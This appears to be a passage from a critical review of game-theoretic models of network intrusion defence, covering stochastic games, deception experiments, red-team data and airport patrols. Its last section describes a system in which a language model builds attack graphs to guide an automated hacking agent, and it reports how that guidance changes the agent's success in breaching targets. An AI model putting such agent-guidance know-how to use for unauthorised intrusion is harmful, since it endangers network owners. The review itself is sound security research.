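Thresholds make learning much easier, because a defender's plan is 7 numbers and an attacker's is 14. The learning algorithm nudges all of a player's thresholds up or down at random, simulates the game with those changes and with the opposite changes, and moves the thresholds towards whichever did better. Each player then mixes over all the best responses it has learned so far. The thresholds are slightly soft, so with a threshold of 0.5, a single plan takes the next step with probability 0.98 at a belief of 0.55 and 0.02 at 0.45.

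#### The test network

To find out what alerts look like, Hammar and Stadler ran a copy of a network with 31 devices, simulated customers and Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system. They recorded alerts over 23,000 stages of 30 seconds, or eight days. Most stages had a weighted alert total below 1,000 whether or not an intrusion was under way, but very high totals were much more common during one.

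One training run took about five hours, and testing its strategies on the copied network took another twelve. HSVI solved the same game to within an error of 5 in under an hour, so with a belief this simple the general algorithm is practical too. The results on the copied network were:

- With the learned strategy, an intrusion lasted two stages on average, or about a minute.
- With a rule that responds once Snort has dropped 100 packets, it lasted three stages. This rule blocked slightly less customer traffic but also less of the attacker's.
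- With a rule that responds to any alert at all, it lasted close to zero stages, because the defender had usually used every response, including closing the gateway, before the attacker began.

The fixed rules also did worse as the attacker adapted to them, while the learned strategy improved. The attacker did best when the defender's belief was around 0.25, where the defender is unsure but not yet worried enough to use up its responses.

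However, the attacker adapts only by choosing when to act. During an intrusion, it draws commands at random from a fixed list, so the model does not cover attackers who choose quieter methods. The alert statistics also stay the same whatever the defender has already blocked. Once the defender is certain of an intrusion, the game is worth zero to both sides, because the model assumes that an attacker who leaves does no further harm. This would change if the intruder left a backdoor behind. For safety reasons, Hammar and Stadler did not test the strategies on a live network.

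### A defender who gets no alerts

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, March 2026) presents a stochastic Stackelberg model in which the attacker is already somewhere on an attack graph and the defender receives no alert before the next decision. The defender therefore never updates a belief about where the attacker is, and treats every position short of the target as equally likely. The model starts a copy of the attacker from each of these positions, and the payoff is the probability that at least one copy reaches the target before the defender returns.

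The defender protects a fixed number of positions and returns at random times. Between visits, the attacker solves an MDP, choosing the next step from each position based on what reconnaissance has revealed about the detectors. If the attacker averages four steps a day and the defender one visit, each step has a 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 chance of coming before the next visit. The chance of completing an unguarded three-step route before that visit is therefore 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, as given earlier. Two visits a day would lower it to 0.30.

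Kouam and Rass compare three levels of attacker knowledge. The attacker may know where the detectors are, may know nothing and treat all placements as equally likely, or may have a belief based on how often the defender has used each placement before. In the last case, the defender can influence that belief by choosing which placements the attacker sees. Suppose two separate three-step routes lead to the target and the defender can guard only one. An attacker who knows which route is guarded takes the other and succeeds with probability 0.51, while one who has to guess succeeds with probability 0.26.

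In tests of the model on attack graphs of the Unguard network and two industrial robots, optimised placement clearly beat simple rules of thumb, and limiting the attacker's reconnaissance helped the defender.

The assumption that the defender cannot see the state fits poorly with the random visits, which are meant to represent organisations with continuous monitoring and a fully staffed security centre. Such an organisation would receive alerts and use them. The model also restricts the defender to fixed placements, on the grounds that staff find random ones hard to carry out. That is fair for people, but an automated system could randomise easily, and an attacker who can find out the strategy but not the actual placement would then have to guess.

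### When the model behind the belief is wrong

All these methods except Kouam and Rass's update beliefs with estimated probabilities. Suppose the defender estimates the alarm's false-alarm rate as 0.1 but it is actually 0.3. After the alert in the first example, the defender's belief in a foothold is 0.79 when it should be 0.56. In the one-stage game, this error doesn't change the defender's choice, because both beliefs are above the threshold of 2/7. With the attacker who attacks one time in fifty, however, the belief is 0.49 when it should be 0.25. The defender then scans when staying idle would be better, which adds 0.4 to the expected loss.

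*Gather or Act?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in tests of training data for incident response. Giving the evidence moderately too much or too little weight did no measurable harm across all decisions. Under one of the two scoring methods, training labels that committed to a single cause did significantly worse than labels assigned with hindsight. In the stress tests, labels that started with too much belief in a faulty link also did significantly worse. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) warns that if the model is outright wrong, none of the mathematical guarantees for planning with beliefs hold. A defence may still work well with a slightly wrong model, but the proof no longer establishes how well.

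*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) cites two papers that don't assume the model is correct. In one, by Hammar, Li and colleagues, players act on a conjecture about the game and revise it as evidence arrives. In the other, Hammar and Li combine Bayesian learning about the model with "belief quantization", which rounds beliefs to a finite grid so that planning becomes an ordinary MDP. With steps of 0.1, the grid has 11 beliefs for a two-state model and 92,378 for a ten-state model.

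The defender can learn about the model in the same way as about the state. Suppose the defender thinks false-alarm rates of 0.1 and 0.3 are equally likely, then sees 5 alerts in 20 stages on a machine known to be clean. The probability of the higher rate rises to about 85%. On a live network, the defender can rarely be certain that a machine is clean, so an attacker can set off harmless alerts for a few weeks before breaking in, which teaches the defender that alerts mean little.

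## How well the models match real attacks and defences

Collins and colleagues point out that security models use an equilibrium to prescribe the defender's strategy, while economists usually use one to predict how players will end up behaving. Players in an economic model can reach the equilibrium without calculating it, by trying things, seeing what works and adjusting. A defender has to calculate the strategy before the attack, which requires knowing every payoff, action and probability in the game, including the attacker's.

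In their review, Collins and colleagues checked how much of this information a defender could really have. They ran two Google Scholar searches on each of six phrases, such as "moving target defense game", one for work from 2017 to 2022 and one for highly cited papers of any date. The searches found 147 papers, and 80 remained after they removed duplicates and papers outside the review's scope. For each remaining paper, they recorded who the players are, when they act, and what they must know before anyone can compute the solution.

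Among the reviewed models, 76% have only two players and 79% use a Nash equilibrium or a close variant. Every type of model requires the defender to know who the attackers are and what they can do. Bayesian games allow some uncertainty, but typically only between two possible sets of payoffs. Twelve of the models are stochastic games, nine of which are about moving target defence. The stochastic games usually also require the defender to know the present state and the attacker's payoffs.

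Collins and colleagues conclude that practitioners scarcely use game theory because the models rarely handle uncertainty about who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. They did not survey security teams, so their claim that practitioners scarcely use it rests on their own knowledge of the field. They also did not compare any model with real attacks, because they regard measuring the parameters as an open problem.

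Some researchers recommend replacing the single game with a family of possible games, which the defender narrows down as evidence comes in. They also recommend that models use noisy alerts, as partially observable games do, and take their numbers from standards such as CVSS or STIX, a common format for describing threats. The family of games can grow quickly, because each flaw that the attacker may or may not know how to exploit doubles the number of possible action sets.

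### Unknown payoffs

Collins and colleagues reproduce a small game from early work on intrusion detection. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Attack | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the alarm | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Do nothing | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |

In equilibrium, the attacker attacks with probability 1/5 and the defender raises the alarm with probability 5/6. The defender's probability depends only on the attacker's payoffs, which the defender is least able to measure. If a successful attack is worth 20 to the attacker instead of the assumed 5, the attacker will always attack, and the defender's expected loss rises from 1 to 1.67.

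Even the defender's payoffs are doubtful. Collins and colleagues object that nobody has justified treating a false alarm as a fifth as bad as a breach. They found no model of this kind that accounts for the effects of bad estimates.

A minimax strategy avoids the first problem because it depends only on the defender's payoffs. In this game, the minimax strategy is to raise the alarm every time, which gives the defender a loss of exactly 1 whatever the attacker's goals. This loss is no greater than the loss at equilibrium, but only because the model leaves out people's tendency to ignore constant alarms.

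A Bayesian game keeps the attacker's payoffs but treats them as uncertain. Suppose some attackers gain 5 from a breach and others gain 20. If the second type makes up less than a fifth of attackers, the defender should still raise the alarm with probability 5/6. If it makes up more than a fifth, the probability rises to 20/21. The defender therefore has to include both types in the model, but only needs to know whether the second type makes up more or less than a fifth of attackers.

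### Attacks that are not on the list

The minimax guarantee holds against any opponent who uses only the actions in the model, so it doesn't cover new kinds of attack. Suppose that in the two-state game the attacker can also trick an employee into giving them access to the network. This always produces a foothold, even if the defender blocks traffic. A defender who keeps to the original equilibrium strategy, which guaranteed an expected loss of at most 1 from a clean start, now has an expected loss of up to 3.5. A defender who knew about the trick would stop blocking and scan slightly more often, which would reduce the expected loss to 2.6.

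*Game-Theoretic Model and Experimental Investigation of Cyber Wargaming* (2018) describes an exercise in which a red team playing the attackers submitted five plans for attacking an industrial plant. One began by cracking the password of the wireless network. In another, the team would coerce an employee into installing malware or a rogue wireless device. In a third, it would pose as a rival employer, interview the plant's staff for information, and then get its own insider hired at the plant. A vulnerability scanner would find only the weakness used in the first of these three plans. The defending team proposed 15 countermeasures, but the red team had shared its plans, which real attackers don't do.

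Collins and colleagues consider the assumption of a known action set incompatible with a stealthy, well-resourced attacker. They find it reasonable in some work on moving target defence, where the attacker uses only published flaws, because commercial scanners can list those. Their proposed remedy, a range of possible action sets, helps only with attacks that the modeller can imagine but is unsure the attacker can carry out.

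### Several attackers, and faster ones

Most models combine all attackers into one. This is harmless if the modelled attacker can do everything the real ones can do together, but usually it can't. In the game with a web server and a mail server, the defender watches the web server with probability 2/3 and expects to lose 4/3 hours. If two attackers hit both servers at once, this defender loses 8/3 hours on average. Always watching the web server would limit the loss to 2 hours.

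The defender may not know how many attackers there are, since one person can control many addresses. Collins and colleagues suggest inferring the number from evidence. They also mention equilibria that withstand collusion, but these allow for any group of players to collude, and criminals and spies may have little reason to work together. A cautious defender can more simply model a single attacker who has the combined actions of several, though this makes the payoff table bigger.

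Most models also let both sides act equally often, but an automated attacker may act many times before a human defender makes one decision. Suppose the attacker in the two-state game can try the exploit three times in a stage, which raises the chance of getting past an idle defender from 1/2 to 7/8. If nothing else changes, a defender who keeps the original strategy loses up to 1.80 from a clean start, compared with 1.39 for one who allows for the faster pace. The modeller can fix this by changing the transition probability, if someone has measured how fast both sides act.

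### Probabilities that go out of date

Transition probabilities are fixed in a stochastic game, but on a real network they change whenever somebody releases a patch or a working exploit. Researchers also find many thousands of new flaws every year, and a model includes none of those found after it was built.

The defender can recalculate the game regularly, although Collins and colleagues found that models seldom specify how or when. Another option is a robust game, in which the defender sets a range for each uncertain number and minimises the worst loss over that range. Suppose the defender in the two-state game knows only that the exploit works between 25% and 75% of the time. Planning for the midpoint, 50%, risks an expected loss of 1.56 if the true figure is 75%. The robust defence blocks with probability 0.32 instead of 0.25, which limits the expected loss to 1.28. But if the exploit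 works only 25% of the time, an attacker who waits can still inflict an expected loss of 1.28, compared with 0.61 for a defender who knew the true figure.

*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) drops the assumption that the players' models are right. It studies "Berk-Nash" equilibria, in which each player responds as well as possible to whichever of their candidate models best fits the evidence. This describes defenders' behaviour more realistically, but defenders can still choose badly if all their candidate models are wrong. For example, a defender who considers only success rates of 25% and 50% will settle on 50% when the true rate is 75%, and will keep blocking too rarely.

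### People as attackers and defenders

A minimax defence limits the defender's loss whether or not the attacker is rational. A defence based on commitment is more vulnerable because it relies on the attacker choosing a particular response.

Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models*, tested deceptive warnings on 100 online workers. Each played an employee trying to steal data from six computers, two of which the defender was monitoring. After choosing a computer, the player might see a warning that it was monitored, and could then attack anyway or withdraw for zero points. Some warnings were false, and the game displayed how likely that was.

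Suppose the defender monitors a computer a third of the time, and the attacker's reward and penalty are equal. The defender always gives a warning when monitoring, and gives a false warning half the time when not monitoring. Half of all warnings are then true, so attacking after a warning is worth zero on average. The theory assumes that an indifferent attacker withdraws, so the attacker attacks only when there is no warning, which is a third of the time. The theory also predicted a 33% attack rate for the whole experiment, but the players attacked about 79% of the time.

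Cranford and colleagues attribute this to how people learn. They built a computer model that chooses actions based on memories of similar situations. Its behaviour matched the players' only when it also stored its predictions, which made it keep attacking after a loss. Without the stored predictions, it attacked only 49% of the time.

The design of the defence may explain part of the result more simply. The bluffs made attackers exactly indifferent, so they lost nothing on average by ignoring a warning. If the defender bluffed somewhat less often, attackers who ignored warnings would do worse on average. The earlier commitment example used the same approach, monitoring a server slightly more than half the time. Cranford and colleagues instead propose adapting the warnings to each attacker's past behaviour. In simulations, this reduced attacks by only 2.7%, though it moved some of them towards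 monitored computers.

#### A guarantee that brought no advantage

In *An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception Using CyberVAN*, Aggarwal, Thakoor and colleagues tested a defence based on a zero-sum game on 30 people, most of whom had or were studying for a cybersecurity degree. In each of five rounds, participants scanned 12 virtual machines that the defender had disguised, then chose one machine to attack and one exploit to use. Half of the participants faced disguises that minimised a rational attacker's expected score, and the other half faced random disguises.

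Participants in both groups scored less overall than a rational attacker would have, as the theory predicts, because the optimal disguises limit what even the best attacker can earn on average. But the groups did not differ significantly in successful attacks or points. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Many participants preferred an exploit that was sure to work over one with a higher expected score. In one round, most chose a machine worth only 2 points because success was certain. A defender who knows about such a habit can take advantage of it, at some risk. In the two-state game, if intruders with a foothold always exfiltrate data instead of hiding, the equilibrium defence loses 5, while a defender who always scans loses at most 0.5. If the intruders then learn to hide, the loss from always scanning rises to 8.

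#### Defenders who know the probabilities

Defenders also depart from the theory. In *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), 80 online workers from the software industry defended a six-node attack graph over 40 rounds against a program that learned from its own rewards. All the workers saw the payoffs, and half also saw transition probabilities based on the attacker's current behaviour. This information is essential in a stochastic game, but the workers who had it did not protect a statistically significant amount of additional data.

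The players followed a simpler rule and were more likely to defend the same node again after a success than after a failure, unlike the study's automated defenders. The probabilities may still help people in ways the experiment missed. All scores were close to the maximum because the attacker could compromise at most one node per round, and the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences. The attacker also acted mostly at random in the early rounds. Even so, a security team is unlikely to benefit from transition probabilities unless software turns them into a recommended action.

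### Evidence from red teams

The GAMBiT project provides better evidence of how intruders behave than experiments with online workers playing for a few dollars. About 60 people who had passed a hacking test each spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network. Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025) published the keystrokes, commands, network traffic, alerts and hourly questionnaires in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*. They describe a notable lack of realistic data that record both what attackers do and why.

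*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) reports experiments that tested psychological traps, not equilibrium strategies. The traps included accounts that looked like administrators' but had no special rights, and a note with tempting passwords that were risky to use. Attackers in a network without traps aimed 68% of their commands at machines on the real route to the target, compared with 50% for attackers who faced traps. Those who faced traps also made less progress and set off more alerts on one important machine. The two groups took part in different months, so other differences between them may have contributed to these results.

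The slow pace of the attacks may be the most useful result for a modeller. The researchers ranked progress from 1 at the entry point to 12 at the deepest targets, and most participants never got past 2. A model that gives each step a success probability of one half would predict a much faster intrusion unless its stages lasted many hours. Modellers could use the command logs to estimate these probabilities better and to list the actions that skilled people try. The logs don't show how attackers respond to a defender who changes strategy, because the traps stayed the same throughout.

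Attackers' beliefs about the defence also affect their behaviour. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021), a survey, describes a study in which 130 red-team members tried to penetrate a network. Those who knew that the defender was using deception took much longer to act. An ordinary stochastic game cannot represent this effect because it assumes that both players know the state and the rules.

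### Patrol schedules at airports and ports

Game theory has had more practical success in physical security. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using a program based on a Stackelberg game to randomise its checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Coast Guard began scheduling port patrols in a similar way in 2011. Cranford and colleagues also mention schedules for air marshals and anti-poaching patrols.

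These problems fit their models unusually well. An airport has a short, stable list of places to guard. An attacker can watch the patrols for weeks, as a Stackelberg game assumes. The program produces a timetable that staff can follow without knowing game theory. The defender doesn't have to work out what state the airport is in, or estimate how one successful attack changes the chances of the next.

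Even in this field, the payoffs come from experts' judgement, and serious attacks on airports are so rare that their absence is weak evidence that the schedules work. The deployments show that organisations will use a game-theoretic defence when it needs few inputs and its advice is easy to carry out. Stochastic games for networks seldom meet either condition, and even Hammar and Stadler tested theirs on a copy of a network rather than a live one.

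### Attack graphs written by language models

In *Cybersecurity AI* (January 2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues try to automate building the model. In their system, a language model draws an attack graph from the log of an automated hacking agent. A program then computes an equilibrium of a game on this graph, and the system adds a short summary of the result to the agent's instructions. It repeats this cycle about every 80 tool calls. The game is related to Kouam and Rass's model, in which the attacker takes a random number of steps between the defender's inspections.

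When drawing the graphs for five real exercises, the language models found 70% to 90% of the nodes that human experts had included. They usually took less than a minute, compared with 30 to 90 minutes for the experts. Computing the equilibrium took a few milliseconds.

The main test was a practice target with Shellshock, a well-known flaw from 2014, and a limit of about 40 minutes per run:

| Guidance for the agent | Successful runs |
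|---|---|
| None | 2 of 15 |
| Equilibrium, summarised by fixed rules | 3 of 15 |
| Equilibrium, summarised by a language model | 6 of 14 |

According to the abstract, adding the summary raised success from 20.0% to 42.9%, but those are the rates for the two kinds of summary. Without guidance, the rate was 13.3%. The samples are small, with 2 successes in 15 attempts without guidance and 6 in 14 with the more successful summary. If the guidance had no effect, a difference at least this large would have a probability of about 0.11 by Fisher's exact test.

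It is also unclear whether the equilibrium itself helped. With the fixed rules, it added one success. Most of the gain came from having a language model write the advice, and no experiment tested such advice when it wasn't based on an equilibrium. An agent might do just as well with a regular summary of what it has found so far.

The numbers on the graph measure how many messages, how much text and how much money the agent used before reaching the next weakness, not its probability of success. By the message count alone, a weakness found 21 messages after the previous one in a log of 101 would score 0.8. The program treats these scores as probabilities. In one example, it calculates that the attacker can guarantee a 3.5% chance of success, but a real attacker's chance could be very different.

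Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also had teams of agents attack and defend in two contests that they rate as very easy. Each guided team played against an unguided one, and the remaining matches were ties:

| Who received guidance | First contest: won, lost | Second contest: won, lost |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 33%, 43% | 19%, 24% |
| Defender only | 57%, 29% | 25%, 15% |
| Both, with separate graphs | 53%, 24% | 14%, 32% |
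| Both, with one shared graph | 38%, 33% | 52%, 29% |

Guiding only the attacker did worse than no guidance in both contests. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest that the attacker became fixated on routes that no longer worked. The teams with a shared graph won more than they lost in both contests, but their agents also shared all their other information, which alone may have helped. The paper reports 25 matches per pairing, which would make every percentage a multiple of 4, but the published percentages fit totals of about 17 to 22 matches.

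Seven of the nine authors work for Alias Robotics, the company that sells the language model used in all of these runs and contests.
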